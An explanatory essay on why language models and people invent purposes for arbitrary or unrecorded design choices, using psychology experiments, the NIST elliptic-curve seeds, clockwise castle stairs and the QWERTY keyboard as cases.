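# Invented purposes in AI explanations of arbitrary design choices

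## What it means to invent a purpose

A language model is a computer program that answers questions by producing text. When asked why something is the way it is, it sometimes gives a purpose that nobody ever had. An invented purpose is one stated as the actual reason for a choice when the record does not support it. The record is whatever evidence survives of how the choice came about, such as maps, minutes, notes in code, or the memories of people who were present.

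Explaining a thing by its purpose, which philosophers call teleological explanation, is often right. A kettle, for example, has a spout for pouring. Such explanations go wrong most easily with contingent choices, which could readily have been different and resulted from how events happened to go.

Here are three made-up cases. A village street has a bend. The oldest surviving map, from 1840, shows the bend, and no older document mentions it. A club wants its members' forms in by Thursday, and the minutes record the vote on that rule but not the discussion. An old program waits 37 seconds before retrying a failed connection, and the programmer who wrote the line left only the note "add retry delay".

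| Question | An answer that invents a purpose | An answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the street bend? | "The villagers laid it out that way to slow carts before they reached the houses." | "The bend is already on the 1840 map, and no document I have seen explains it." |
| Why are forms due on Thursday? | "The committee chose Thursday to have the weekend for reading them." | "The committee voted for Thursday, and the minutes give no reason." |
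| Why does the program wait 37 seconds? | "The programmer picked a prime number so that retries would not fall in step with other timed jobs." | "A delay keeps the program from flooding a server that is down. Nothing in the code or its notes explains why it is 37 seconds." |

The answers in the middle column all sound sensible and describe real benefits. Bends do slow carts, for example. But there is no evidence that the people who made these choices made them for those benefits. The honest answer about the program also includes a reason for having a delay, along with an admission that the reason for its length is unknown. One "why" question about a design often combines several, so there may be an excellent reason for the delay even if there was none for choosing 37.

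### Purpose, mechanism and history

The word "why" can ask for a purpose (what is this for?), a mechanism (how does it work?) or a history (how did it come to be?). A purpose for the program's wait would be to give the server time to restart. The mechanism is that the program starts a timer and does nothing until it runs out. A history might be that the programmer copied the line from an earlier project. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, illustrate the difference between mechanism and history with a clock, which ticks because a motor turns a gear, and the Grand Canyon, which exists because a river wore away rock over a long time.

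People rarely notice the ambiguity in "why" questions. In *Implicit questions shape information preferences* (2020), the same psychologists showed 100 American adults a series of "why" questions and asked what the questioner really wanted to know. For a baking tool full of holes, the options were "what is the purpose of the holes?" and "how did the holes form?". Participants chose the question about purpose 95% of the time for man-made objects, and the question about formation 87% of the time for rocks and other lifeless natural things. They had only those two options, so the study did not measure how many would have accepted "for no particular reason" as an answer. The results suggest that people will usually hear a "why" question about a street, a rule or a program as a request for a purpose.

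An explanation of a mechanism can be accurate without helping the questioner understand anything new. For example, someone who asks why a program waits 37 seconds might be told, "It waits 37 seconds because line 212 sets the delay to 37."

Purpose and history are harder to pull apart, because a claim about why something exists is a claim about its past. The philosopher Larry Wright turned this into a test in 1976, which Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, summarise. A function F explains a thing X if and only if

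1. F is a consequence of X, and
2. X is there because it results in F.

Windscreen wipers meet both conditions. *Function and Teleology*, a handbook chapter, points out that they clear water and that manufacturers fit them for that reason. The throbbing sound of a heart meets only the first condition, because hearts make the sound but animals don't have hearts because of it. On present evidence, the village bend also meets only the first. Carts slow down there, but nobody has shown that the street bends because carts would slow down. In Lombrozo and Carey's experiments, people accepted an explanation by purpose only when the function had helped bring the thing about, and some participants wanted more than that.

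Some philosophers, including Robert Cummins, object that functions don't depend on history. On their view, the heart's function is whatever it contributes to circulation now. Someone who takes that view may fairly say that the bend serves to slow traffic today, but this describes the present street without explaining why it bends.

### Six reason statuses

What a good answer looks like depends on what the record contains. The reason status of a choice is a label for that.

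| Reason status | What the record contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented purpose | Evidence that the makers chose the thing for a particular end | The secretary wrote: "Thursday, so that the treasurer can bank the fees on Friday." |
| Outside constraint | Evidence that something beyond the makers' control ruled out the alternatives | Letters show that a landowner refused to sell a corner plot, so the street had to go round it. |
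| Inherited or copied | Evidence that the makers took the thing over from somewhere else | The club adopted an older club's rulebook word for word, Thursday included. |
| Arbitrary pick | Evidence that the makers settled on one option without preferring it | The programmer wrote: "anything over 30 will do, so 37." |
| Disputed | Accounts that contradict one another | Two founders of the club remember different reasons for Thursday. |
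| Unrecorded | Nothing that bears on the reason | The street is on the 1840 map, and no older document mentions it. |

Copying doesn't settle whether a choice had a reason, since the older club may have had one. People find the arbitrary pick the hardest explanation to believe. Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice needs a reason. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser answered by separating choosing, which means deciding for reasons, from picking, which means taking one option when nothing favours it over the others. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who wants a sweet and may take only one from a bowl of identical sweets. The guest has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to prefer any particular one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work on public policy draws on their paper, adds that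 government officials sometimes do well to pick. A committee that needs a deadline but does not care which day it falls on is in the same position as the guest.

### "No known reason" and "there was no reason"

To support the claim that a design choice has no known reason, someone must have checked the places where a reason would be recorded. Finding nothing there seldom proves that there was no reason, because that is a claim about what happened and not just about the record.

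The lack of a recorded reason is stronger evidence that there was none when a reason would probably have been recorded. Suppose the club's secretary writes down the committee's reasons 90% of the time, and the committee was equally likely to have had a reason for choosing Thursday or not. The minutes then have a 10% chance of giving no reason if there was one, and a 100% chance if there was none. If they give no reason, the probability that there was none is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. For a lane older than any map of it, perhaps one reason in a hundred survives on paper. With the same starting odds, finding no record raises the probability that there was no reason only to 1/(1 + 0.99), or just over 50%.

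Better evidence for "there was no reason" is a positive account of how the choice was made, like the programmer's note that any number over 30 would do. Cryptographers recently got such an account for a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that many digital signatures rely on, which the American standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve comes with a "seed", a 20-byte string that determines some of its parameters. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds with no explanation, and people came up with their own. One story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Others suspected that the agency had picked seeds whose curves it could break.

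In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, worked out where the seeds came from. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure and reports rewriting it independently to check the claim. Somebody fed the computer's clock reading into an ordinary random number generator, drew 20 bytes at a time, and tested whether each draw gave a valid curve. The seed for the P-256 curve was draw number 1,842 from a clock reading of 16 August 1997. Whoever did this had good reason to want a random seed but no reason to prefer this one over another that gave a valid curve.

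Before that week, the right answer was "no known reason". Saying "there was no reason" would have been as unsupported as the joke or sabotage explanations. The discovery also counts directly against a hidden design. Valsorda estimates that an agency that could choose its clock reading and pick from the first 16 suitable candidates would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. A known proposal for planting a weak curve would have exploited 70 bits.

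The choice of seeds still has no single explanation. The clock reading was arbitrary, and the test for a valid curve was an outside constraint. But the procedure yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and the reason the others dropped out is still unrecorded. Valsorda found no good explanation, though a bug is possible.

False denial is the opposite of inventing a purpose. It means telling someone that a choice has no reason, or no known reason, when one is on record.

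### What a language model can say when it does not know

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. They then train it further on answers that people or other programs have rated, or that a computer can check, so that it produces more answers like the ones that scored well. Neither stage necessarily includes the minutes of a particular small club. Unless the user pastes them in or the model can search for them, its answer about why the club chose Thursday may rest on text about clubs in general.

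A model can abstain, which means declining to give a substantive answer because it doesn't know the answer. "I don't know why your club chose Thursday" is an abstention. "No reason is recorded" is a claim about what the club's minutes contain, and a model that has never had access to them has no basis for making it.

A model's explanation can also include a confidence level, in words or as a percentage. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. About eighty of every hundred answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. A model that gives its explanations 90% confidence but is right one time in five is badly calibrated, even if its tone is modest.

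### Guesses, later uses and plain mistakes

"Perhaps the committee wanted the weekend to read the forms, though nothing in the minutes confirms it" is a labelled guess, which is acceptable as long as the label makes clear that evidence is missing. British general elections are a real example similar to the club's rule. The UK Parliament's *General elections* page explains that no statute requires a Thursday, although every general election since 1935 has fallen on one. A 2019 New Statesman article went through the popular theories: Thursday was market day, or the day before payday, when men would be sober, or far enough from Sunday to limit the church's influence. Its writer preferred the theory that a Thursday vote gives a new prime minister the weekend to form a government, but admitted finding no support for it or for the theories about drink and the church.

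Stylist's *General Election 2024* (2024) covers much the same material, but says Thursday was "probably picked for practical, social and cultural reasons" and Fridays "weren't in favour" because people go to the pub. It also says politicians "probably" wanted to keep voting and alcohol apart. Readers will take "probably" to mean that the evidence leans that way, but the New Statesman writer had found nothing to support the theories about drink and the church.

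A use that arose later is easy to mistake for an original purpose, because the use is real. On Unix systems, ordinary directory listings omit files whose names begin with a dot, and programs keep their settings in such files. According to Pike (2022), in *A Lesson in Shortcuts*, this rule began as a shortcut. The early developers wanted to keep two navigation entries, named "." and "..", out of the listing, and one of them had the program skip every name starting with a dot. Other programmers then began using this side effect to hide files. Pike is "pretty sure" that nobody intended hidden files. A programmer who starts a settings file's name with a dot today does so to hide it, but the original test was meant to hide only the two navigation entries.

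Inventing a purpose is different from getting a fact wrong. A model that gives the delay as 30 seconds, or dates the map to 1814, has made a factual error. If it reports that the street curves round a pond that never existed, it has made up a history. An invented purpose can turn out to be true. The committee may really have wanted its weekend, but the answer was still at fault because it presented this as known without evidence.

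### The animistic fallacy

Many invented purposes rest on the assumption that if something exists or forms a pattern, somebody must have intended it. The economist Thomas Sowell called this the animistic fallacy in *Knowledge and Decisions* (1980). The name recalls the belief that spirits move the physical world, and Sowell compares the reasoning to saying that leaves rustle because someone is deliberately moving them.

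Sowell objects to treating intention as the default explanation before anyone has looked at the evidence. He does not deny that intentions have effects, or claim that they usually matter less than unplanned processes. He draws on Adam Smith, Marx and Darwin, who all explained order without assuming that someone had designed it, and quotes Engels on social life, "what emerges is something that no one willed." In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012) reproduces, Sowell describes history as mostly the net result of "innumerable strivings" and not as a series of intentions fulfilled.

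People tend to see purposes even in things nobody made, so the fallacy is harder to catch with streets, rules and programs, which people did make, than with leaves. Suppose walkers once skirted a patch of mud, carts followed their path, and villagers later built houses along the ruts. The walkers wanted dry feet, the carters wanted a firm track, and the villagers wanted houses by the road, so the street bends without anyone having intended it to.

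## How people over-attribute purpose, and how it was measured

Psychologists who study unwarranted purposes have mostly asked people about rocks, ponds, trees and animals. Nobody designed these things, so an experimenter can mark "the rock is pointy so that animals won't sit on it" as wrong without checking historical records. Explanations of streets and club rules are harder to mark, because the people who made them may have had reasons. One line of research comes closer to these cases by studying conventions, such as drinking orange juice at breakfast.

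### Rocks, ponds and sand

Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, showed 48 schoolchildren and 16 university students pictures of four prehistoric animals, each paired with a nonliving thing from its surroundings: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune or a green stone. The experimenter asked, for example, why the rocks were so pointy, and offered one physical answer and one that gave a purpose. The physical answer was that bits of material had piled up over a long time. For the purpose, half the participants heard that the rocks were pointy "so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them", and the other half heard that they were pointy so that an itchy animal could scratch itself on them. Participants chose the answer that made most sense to them or suggested their own.

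The plain phrase "so that" was deliberate. In an earlier experiment by Frank Keil, seven- and eight-year-olds preferred explanations based on purpose for why plants are green, but physical explanations for why emeralds are green. Keil worded the purpose explanations with phrases like "it helps there be more of them", which people normally use about living things. The children may have been rejecting an odd way of talking about emeralds rather than the idea that their colour had a purpose.

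Kelemen then repeated the experiment with new participants, who first had a short illustrated lesson on how clouds form. The lesson described only physical processes, and the experimenter asked everyone to think like a scientist. The table shows how often participants chose a purpose when asked about the lifeless things.

| Group | First study | Second study, after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| First grade (about 7 years old) | 71% | 68% |
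| Second grade (about 8) | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth grade (about 10) | 57% | 44% |
| University students | 11% | 11% |

Random choices would score 50% on average. The lesson made no statistically significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that the children had mistaken the first study for a storytelling game. The individual percentages are rough because each group had only 16 people and each person was asked about only four lifeless objects, but the gap between the younger children and the adults is far too wide to be chance.

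The adults still chose purposes where they had learned that purposes apply. In the first study, they chose one 81% of the time for an animal's body parts when the purpose benefited the animal itself.

The children could not choose "nobody knows", so some may have picked a purpose because they had no better option. That can't fully explain the result, because Kelemen had earlier asked preschoolers what various things were "for" and told them they could say "nothing". They still said that mountain peaks were "to climb". The habit also doesn't depend on a Western religious upbringing, since Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues found the same bias in China.

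Kelemen offers two interpretations of the results. Children may really think rocks are designed, or they may use purposes as placeholders when they have no other explanation, because they learn early what spoons and other man-made objects are for. The experiments do not show which interpretation is right. If the second is, adults should be most likely to invent a purpose when they have no other explanation. An educated adult knows about erosion, for example, but not how a particular club came to choose Thursday.

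### Judgements against the clock

The adults might have scored low for rocks because they had learned to suppress an inclination. Psychologists tested this by making people answer quickly. Rottman (2017) explains that speed interrupts careful thinking, so people's answers should reveal what they fall back on.

Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset tested this with undergraduates in 2009. Students who had to answer quickly accepted more explanations that gave an unwarranted purpose, but made no more mistakes on other kinds of explanation. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston then ran a harder test in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). They asked physicists, chemists and geologists at leading American universities to judge explanations true or false, either quickly or with no time limit, and compared their answers with those of undergraduates and members of the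 public of similar age to the scientists.

The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purposes overall than either comparison group. But they too accepted more under time pressure, while staying accurate on the other items. In a second study, humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists. Long education seems to reduce the habit, and a career in science has no detectable further effect.

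Those "other items" carry much of the argument. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (2018), repeated the procedure and describe a set of 100 one-sentence explanations. Thirty gave unwarranted purposes for natural things, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The other seventy were controls:

- 20 true and 30 false explanations by mechanism
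- 10 true and 10 plainly false explanations by purpose

The false and true controls detect, respectively, people who tend to press "true" regardless of the sentence and people who distrust any explanation that cites a purpose. Without both kinds of control, a high score on the thirty test sentences could have several explanations.

Liquin and Lombrozo tested 171 adults online and gave the hurried group 4.2 seconds per sentence, a second more than in the 2013 study. Participants accepted 52% of the unwarranted purposes, close to the 47% for members of the public in 2013. Time pressure again raised acceptance, multiplying the odds by about 1.7. Unlike in 2013, it also raised errors on the control sentences, from 10% without a time limit to 20% with one, and there was no sign that it affected judgments about purposes more than other judgments.

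They suggest several reasons for the difference. Their participants had less practice and no breaks, and people who do online tasks for money may rush anyway. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston had also excluded anyone who got fewer than 80% of the controls right, which limited how low their control scores could be. Adults do accept many unwarranted purposes, at roughly the same rate in two separate samples. It is much less certain that people default to explanations based on purpose when under pressure, because hurrying may just lead them to make more mistakes of every kind.

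### When a purpose seems to fit

To explain why some unwarranted purposes persuade people and others don't, Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people check how well a thing's form suits the suggested purpose, which they call structure-function fit. Fur is good for keeping warm but not for smelling things, so nobody believes that animals grow fur to smell with. The check is useful because a good fit seldom comes about by accident. But a nose suits holding up glasses very well, and it didn't evolve for that. People designed glasses to fit noses. The village bend suits slowing carts just as well.

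Liquin and Lombrozo ran five experiments with 852 adults, including the 171 who judged sentences under time pressure. The other four experiments used imaginary animals, such as "yugrens" with large paws, and participants judged how satisfying an explanation would be if it were true. These four experiments therefore measured how appealing people found an explanation, not whether they believed it.

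In the first, 201 people each rated one explanation of how a trait had evolved. More detail about the process made the explanation more satisfying if it mentioned no function. If the explanation did mention a function, saying that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground, extra detail made no reliable difference. But those ratings were already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

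The second experiment avoided this problem by having 178 people compare a more detailed explanation with a less detailed one, on a scale from 3 (strongly prefer the detailed one) to −3. Adding a specific function to both explanations lowered the preference for detail by 1.8 points compared with giving no function. Saying only that the trait "serves an important function", without naming the function, lowered the preference by 1.1 points. Adding a sentence about something else had no significant effect. So people became less interested in how a thing had come about once they heard that it had a function, even when they weren't told what the function was.

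The third experiment had 161 participants, and those whose explanations mentioned a function also rated how well each trait fitted that function. These ratings were better predictors of which explanation participants preferred than five other ratings, including how useful the function was for survival. The fourth experiment, with 141 participants, replaced the traits with nonsense terms, such as "dorastic mintels" that were good for blending in with the surroundings, so participants couldn't know what the traits were. Ratings of fit still predicted their preferences.

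To find out why, Liquin and Lombrozo shuffled the fit ratings among people who had judged the same item. For real traits, the shuffled ratings were still linked to preferences, because people broadly agreed about which traits fitted which functions. The link disappeared for nonsense traits. Each participant seems to have imagined a body part that would suit the function, then judged the explanation by what they had imagined.

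In the timed experiment, each extra point of fit on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of accepting an unwarranted purpose by about 1.6 under time pressure and 2.1 without it. (The paper describes these figures as increases of 163% and 206% in probability, but they are odds ratios.) Without time pressure, one more point of fit would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 67%. The link between fit and acceptance was no weaker for sentences about non-living things than for sentences about plants and animals.

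Taking more time evidently does not stop people from accepting a purpose that fits well. However, participants rated fit after judging the same sentences true or false, so accepting a purpose may have made it seem to fit better. A test of invented purposes still needs to control for fit, because a model that avoids giving a silly purpose for a rule may still give one that fits well.

### Orange juice at breakfast

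Conventions are closer to arbitrary design choices than rocks are. In *The inherence heuristic* (2014), Cimpian and Salomon ask why people drink orange juice at breakfast and why girls wear pink. They propose that people explain such patterns with a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that relies on built-in features of the things involved rather than on their history.

Cimpian and Salomon describe a rapid process that people don't notice. When someone wonders why people drink orange juice at breakfast, they recall whatever comes to mind most easily about each. Cimpian and Salomon call this search the "mental shotgun", a term they adapt from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It turns up facts such as that orange juice smells refreshing and that breakfast is in the morning. It seldom turns up the history of the custom, which most people never learned and the rest don't often think about.

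People then form a story from these facts, for instance that the smell of citrus helps people wake up. This is easier with few facts, since there is less to reconcile. The story is a hunch that feels effortless, and people usually accept it because looking for a better one would take work. In effect, they have answered an easier question, "which built-in features explain this?", instead of the one they started with.

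In the early 1900s the California Fruit Growers Exchange had more oranges than it could sell and looked for new ways to market them. Its 1929 annual report describes magazine advertising that reached 28½ million homes and promoted, among other things, "orange juice for breakfast". Colour conventions for children's clothes have changed since 1890, when the *Ladies' Home Journal* was advising blue for girls and pink for boys.

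Orange juice at breakfast is therefore contingent but not purposeless, since the growers wanted to sell oranges. People are wrong about whose purpose it was and what that purpose was.

Explaining something by its built-in features is also slightly different from inventing a purpose. Cimpian and Salomon count a feature as inherent if a perfect duplicate of the thing would have to share it. A duplicate orange would have the same shape and chemistry, but not the same location or past. "Girls wear pink because pink is delicate" relies on an inherent feature and mentions no purpose. It becomes an invented purpose when someone adds that parents chose pink to express delicacy.

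Most of the evidence in the 2014 article came from experiments that psychologists, including Cimpian, had run for other reasons. In one group of studies, Cimpian and several colleagues told four- and five-year-olds about an unfamiliar game called "gorp". When told that boys are really good at it, the children tended to say that boys are smart, but when told that one particular boy was good at it, they more often said that he had practised.

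Cimpian and Salomon also asked American college students whether "giraffe" was a particularly appropriate name or whether people could just as easily have called the animal something else. Most thought another name would have worked, but one wrote that the word captures the animal's height "with the use of the double fs".

Students who saw names as fitting also tended to agree with statements such as "it seems natural that engagement rings typically have diamonds", though the correlation was modest (0.31). Agreement is not always a mistake. Someone who knew about the growers' glut could sensibly agree with another of the statements, that there are good reasons why people drink orange juice at breakfast.

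The gorp result illustrates a limit on the habit, which Cimpian and Salomon expect to be weaker for single cases than for broad patterns because people tend to remember the history of individual things. A family knows that its dog came from a shelter, for example, but dogs in general did not come from one. By that reasoning, "Why do village streets bend?" should get more built-in explanations than "Why does our street bend?", at least from villagers who know something of the street's past.

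Four later studies tested the role of memory directly. Two tested whether inherent facts about a thing come to mind more easily than facts about its history or surroundings, and two tested whether this difference carries over into the explanations people produce. The results supported both steps. The proposal now has considerably stronger support than it did in 2014, when the idea of a memory search was mostly inferred from other research on quick judgements.

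### Does the habit need its own heuristic?

The philosophers Khalidi and Mugg, in *The inherent bias in positing an inherence heuristic* (2014), accept that people lean on inherent features but doubt that a special mental process is needed to explain this. They object partly that the line between inherent and other features is blurred, which makes it hard to be sure which kind people are using in an experiment. For example, orange juice is tangy only to creatures with tongues like ours, so its tang seems to be a fact about juice and people together. And if a wireless router stops working after someone steps on it, the accident is part of its history, but the damage is now inside the router.

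Khalidi and Mugg's larger objection is that facts about the world may be enough to explain the habit. Size, shape and material are easy to see, and they often explain how physical objects behave, much better than an object's owner or date of manufacture does. People would then think of these features first because they are obvious and useful. Khalidi and Mugg also suggest, somewhat playfully, that Cimpian and Salomon may have used the same heuristic themselves when they explained a human habit by a built-in feature of the mind.

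In their reply, Cimpian and Salomon say there is little real disagreement. Their heuristic uses whatever facts come to mind most easily, whether or not they are inherent. Its name reflects that these facts are usually inherent, but it will also use a fact about history or ownership if that is easy to recall. They say that their definition needs only ordinary intuitions about what belongs to a thing, and they cite evidence that people consistently regard lemons as sour simply because they are lemons.

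The reply works, but it changes what the theory predicts. If the bias comes from ease of recall, it should shrink when people have the history fresh in mind, and its content should depend on what they are thinking about. Khalidi and Mugg point out that for man-made things, function tends to matter more than inherent features. A chair can be wood or steel, but it is a chair because people sit on it. So the first thing that comes to mind about a street, a rule or a program may well be a use. The same quick process that produces "pink is delicate" for a colour would produce "to slow the carts" for a bend in a street. The studies of orange juice and giraffes did not test this extension of the theory.

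### From "is" to "ought"

A mistaken story about orange juice does little harm, but Cimpian and Salomon argue that such stories have consequences in other cases, because a pattern that seems to follow from the nature of things also seems permanent. Someone who thinks girls wear pink because pink is feminine will find it hard to imagine that boys ever wore it. A historical explanation describes how the pattern began, which suggests that it could have turned out differently.

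Christina Tworek and Cimpian later studied how children and adults move from explaining a pattern to thinking it is right. They concluded that explaining common practices by inherent features leads people to judge that things ought to be done that way.

In a 1990 experiment, Curt Hoffman and Nancy Hurst prompted the first part of this reasoning with very little information. They told participants about two groups of aliens on a distant planet, the Orinthians, who tended to work in business, and the Ackmians, who tended to work in research and education. Participants inferred that the groups had personalities to match, with sociable, self-assured Orinthians and solitary, intellectual Ackmians, without considering the planet's history. Cimpian and Salomon connect this with how people attribute poverty to the supposed failings of the poor, or men's political power to their supposed gift for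 leadership.

A competing explanation for the political cases is that people defend the existing order because they find it comforting to believe it is fair. Cimpian and Salomon accept that such motives play a part, and suggest that they make flattering stories easier to recall and less likely to face scrutiny. But nobody has a personal stake in the careers of Orinthians, so comfort is unlikely to account for that result.

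An invented purpose for a design choice can do similar damage on a smaller scale. A club member who hears that the committee chose Thursday to leave the weekend for reading will hesitate to propose Friday, because the change would seem to spoil a plan. If the member hears that nobody recorded a reason, they only have to consider which day suits people now. A programmer who believes somebody carefully chose a 37-second delay may leave it alone for years.

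### What changes when people made the thing

In the experiments on rocks and trees, the suggested purpose was always wrong. For human-made things, a purpose is a sensible first guess, because people usually do make things for reasons. The same habit can therefore produce very different error rates. Someone who accepts every suggested purpose would be wrong 100% of the time on Kelemen's lifeless objects, but would go beyond the evidence only 10% of the time on a set of club rules where the minutes confirm the suggested purpose in nine cases out of ten. So the 52% that Liquin and Lombrozo found doesn't predict how often people, let alone language models, will invent a purpose for a deadline.

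The tasks also differ, because most of these experiments gave people an explanation to accept, reject or rate, while a model that answers "Why are forms due on Thursday?" has to produce the explanation itself, as the children did when they explained who was good at gorp. Accepting a suggested purpose and coming up with one unprompted may be quite different weaknesses, and researchers who have run some of the same tasks on models have had to choose which to measure.

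The designs of these studies are easier to apply to AI models than their percentages are. The controls in the timed studies have direct counterparts for human-made things. A test can include rules with a documented purpose, to catch a model that denies every reason, and rules with an obviously unsuitable purpose attached, to catch one that agrees with anything. The wording of a test also needs care, as Keil's emeralds example shows. Because fit predicted mistakes so well, the arbitrary choices in a test should include some for which a neat purpose comes easily to mind and some for which none does. A time limit is harder to adapt because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware. The nearest equivalent is probably a limit on how much text the model may write while working towards its answer.

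## Finding out why a road, building or rule is as it is

To learn whether the villagers meant the bend in their road to slow carts, someone has to find out how it came to be there. The following steps work for most historical and local choices.

1. Date the feature. Find the latest evidence that it was absent and the earliest evidence that it was present. A street that already bends on an 1840 map did not get its bend to slow cars.
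2. Look for records made at the time, such as contracts, accounts, minutes and letters, and talk to anyone who was there.
3. Check whether the claimed purpose appears in those records. If it appears only in later accounts, follow them back to the earliest one and see what evidence its author had.
4. Compare similar cases in which the purpose could not apply. If footpaths too narrow for carts bend just as much, the carts explain little.
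5. Assign one of the six reason statuses, from documented purpose to unrecorded.
6. Write down where the search went, including the records that held nothing useful and the ones that were missing or closed.

| | Ways to date it | Records from the time | Cases to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street | Successive maps, deeds for the plots along it | Estate papers, council minutes, road accounts | Nearby footpaths and field boundaries |
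| A building | Building accounts, tree rings in the timbers, style of the masonry | Contracts, the owner's letters | Buildings of the same age with a different use |
| A club or workplace rule | Successive editions of the rulebook | Minutes, agenda papers, emails, former officers | The club's other deadlines, the rules of similar clubs |

For a club rule, comparing it with the club's other rules may be the quickest step. If the treasurer also wants subscriptions by Thursday and the librarian wants books back by Thursday, having a free weekend to read forms can't fully explain why forms are due that day. Perhaps the club simply meets on Thursdays. For software, the version history supplies most of the dates and many of the records.

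### Clockwise stairs in castles

Most spiral staircases in the medieval castles of England and Wales turn clockwise on the way up. Tour guides often say this helped the defenders. An attacker climbing the stairs would have the central post on his right, where it would get in the way of his sword. A right-handed defender coming down would have room to swing.

Some of the earliest castle stairs don't fit this explanation. Builders began the White Tower, the oldest part of the Tower of London, in the 1070s, and gave it a clockwise main stair and an anticlockwise one to the battlements. Both surviving spiral stairs in the great tower at Norwich, a royal castle begun in the 1090s, turn anticlockwise. *The Rise of the Anticlockwise Newel Stair* (Guy, 2011) collects more than 85 anticlockwise examples dating from the 1070s to the 1500s. One stair at Dudley, from about 1260, climbs anticlockwise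 to the first floor and clockwise above it.

L. F. Salzman published nearly all the known medieval English building contracts in a single book (Wilson, 2008, *A Mid-Fourteenth Century Contract for the Choir Roof of Glastonbury Abbey*), so historians can search this kind of record almost completely. But a contract may contain very little about design. Hislop, a historian of medieval building, describes one for works at Storeton that gives no details except to imply that some gables would have windows. A 1378 contract for the first phase of Bolton Castle in Yorkshire also survives, and covers matters such as the master mason's pay and workload. The castle has five anticlockwise stairs and possibly four clockwise ones, and Guy could see no obvious reason for the choice of direction.

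The buildings archaeologist James Wright searched for the first appearance of the sword-fighting explanation and reports the results in Triskele Heritage's *Mediaeval Mythbusting Blog #3* (2020). He expected to find it in the work of eighteenth-century antiquarians or nineteenth-century military historians. But Eugène Viollet-le-Duc, a nineteenth-century French architect and military engineer, wrote 43 pages on spiral stairs and concluded that they were only a way of reaching the upper floors.

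The earliest version Wright found is from 1902, more than 800 years after work began on the White Tower. Its author, Theodore Andrea Cook, was an art critic writing about spirals. He was keenly interested in left-handedness and had founded Oxford University's fencing club. In the passage Wright reproduces, Cook reasons from how swordsmen would move and cites no medieval document. A 1912 book on staircases repeated the idea and listed Cook in its bibliography, and from 1939 Sidney Toy's popular books on castles spread it further.

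People who defend the story sometimes answer that anticlockwise stairs mostly date from a later period, when castles had less need to withstand attack. But Wright points out that Edward I's castles at Conwy, Caernarfon and Beaumaris, which he built during his conquest of Wales, have them. Chroniclers took an interest in how sieges ended, and they describe starvation, threats, bribery and trickery, but not battles on the stairs.

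The share of anticlockwise stairs is weaker evidence against the legend than it first appears. Wright estimates that about 30% of surviving stairs turn anticlockwise, and Fake History Hunter's *Medieval staircases were not built going clockwise for the defenders advantage* (2023) uses the same figure to argue that builders had no overwhelming preference. But Guy found that clockwise stairs outnumbered anticlockwise ones by 20 to 1 in the Norman period, and that the ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1 only by 1500. If Norman masons had tossed a coin for each stair, the chance of getting at least 20 clockwise stairs in a set of 21 would have been about 1 in 95,000.

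Norman castle builders favoured clockwise stairs, perhaps for defence or perhaps out of habit, since masons who learned from one another would repeat an early choice whether or not it had a reason. Counting the stairs in Norman churches would help to separate these explanations, because nobody planned to fight there. If church stairs turned clockwise just as often, defence would not be needed to explain the pattern. Guy notes that cathedral builders often paired a clockwise stair with an anticlockwise one.

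The reason for the direction is unrecorded. Guy writes that the choice must have depended on convenience and the practicalities of building, and Wright calls it an architectural decision. Both ideas are more plausible than the explanation about swordsmen, but they are also inferences. Fake History Hunter is more careful, and concedes that nobody can be sure what the builders were thinking until a medieval record turns up that explains it.

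Some reasons for building a spiral stair at all are better supported. Guy points out that it takes up little floor space, and Ryder (2011) argues in *The Spiral Stair or Vice* that it marked the boundary between the more public and more private parts of a castle. Neither reason explains why a stair would turn one way rather than the other.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The American inventor Christopher Latham Sholes developed the QWERTY keyboard in the early 1870s. According to a popular story, he arranged the letters to slow typists down, because the machine jammed when they typed too fast.

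In *On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (2010), Yasuoka and Yasuoka call it nonsense that QWERTY was designed to slow typists down. They trace the early keyboard to the Hughes-Phelps printing telegraph and conclude that its developers were serving people who received messages in Morse code. Sholes made the first sale in 1868, to Porter's Telegraph College in Chicago, according to Wisconsin 101's *Was QWERTY designed to slow down the typist*. Telegraph operators had to write down messages as fast as they came in, which Widespacer's *The hidden secrets of QWERTY* (2015) estimates at about forty words a minute. The Yasuokas argue, in a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Fact of Fiction*, that a keyboard built to slow operators would have made them fall behind the sender.

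That argument is weaker than it seems, because a layout could have limited a fast typist to fifty words a minute and still have suited a telegraph office. A more serious weakness of the story is that nobody has produced a statement by Sholes that he meant to slow typists.

A milder version is that Sholes separated letters that often occur together so that their typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, would not collide. This purpose is often confused with slowing typists down, but fewer collisions would have let them type faster. The economist Neil Kay, in *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins* (2013), used letter statistics to argue that the layout was a good solution to jamming and not a fluke. But the Yasuokas found that the arrangement changed very often during development, so no single purpose is likely to explain the position of every key.

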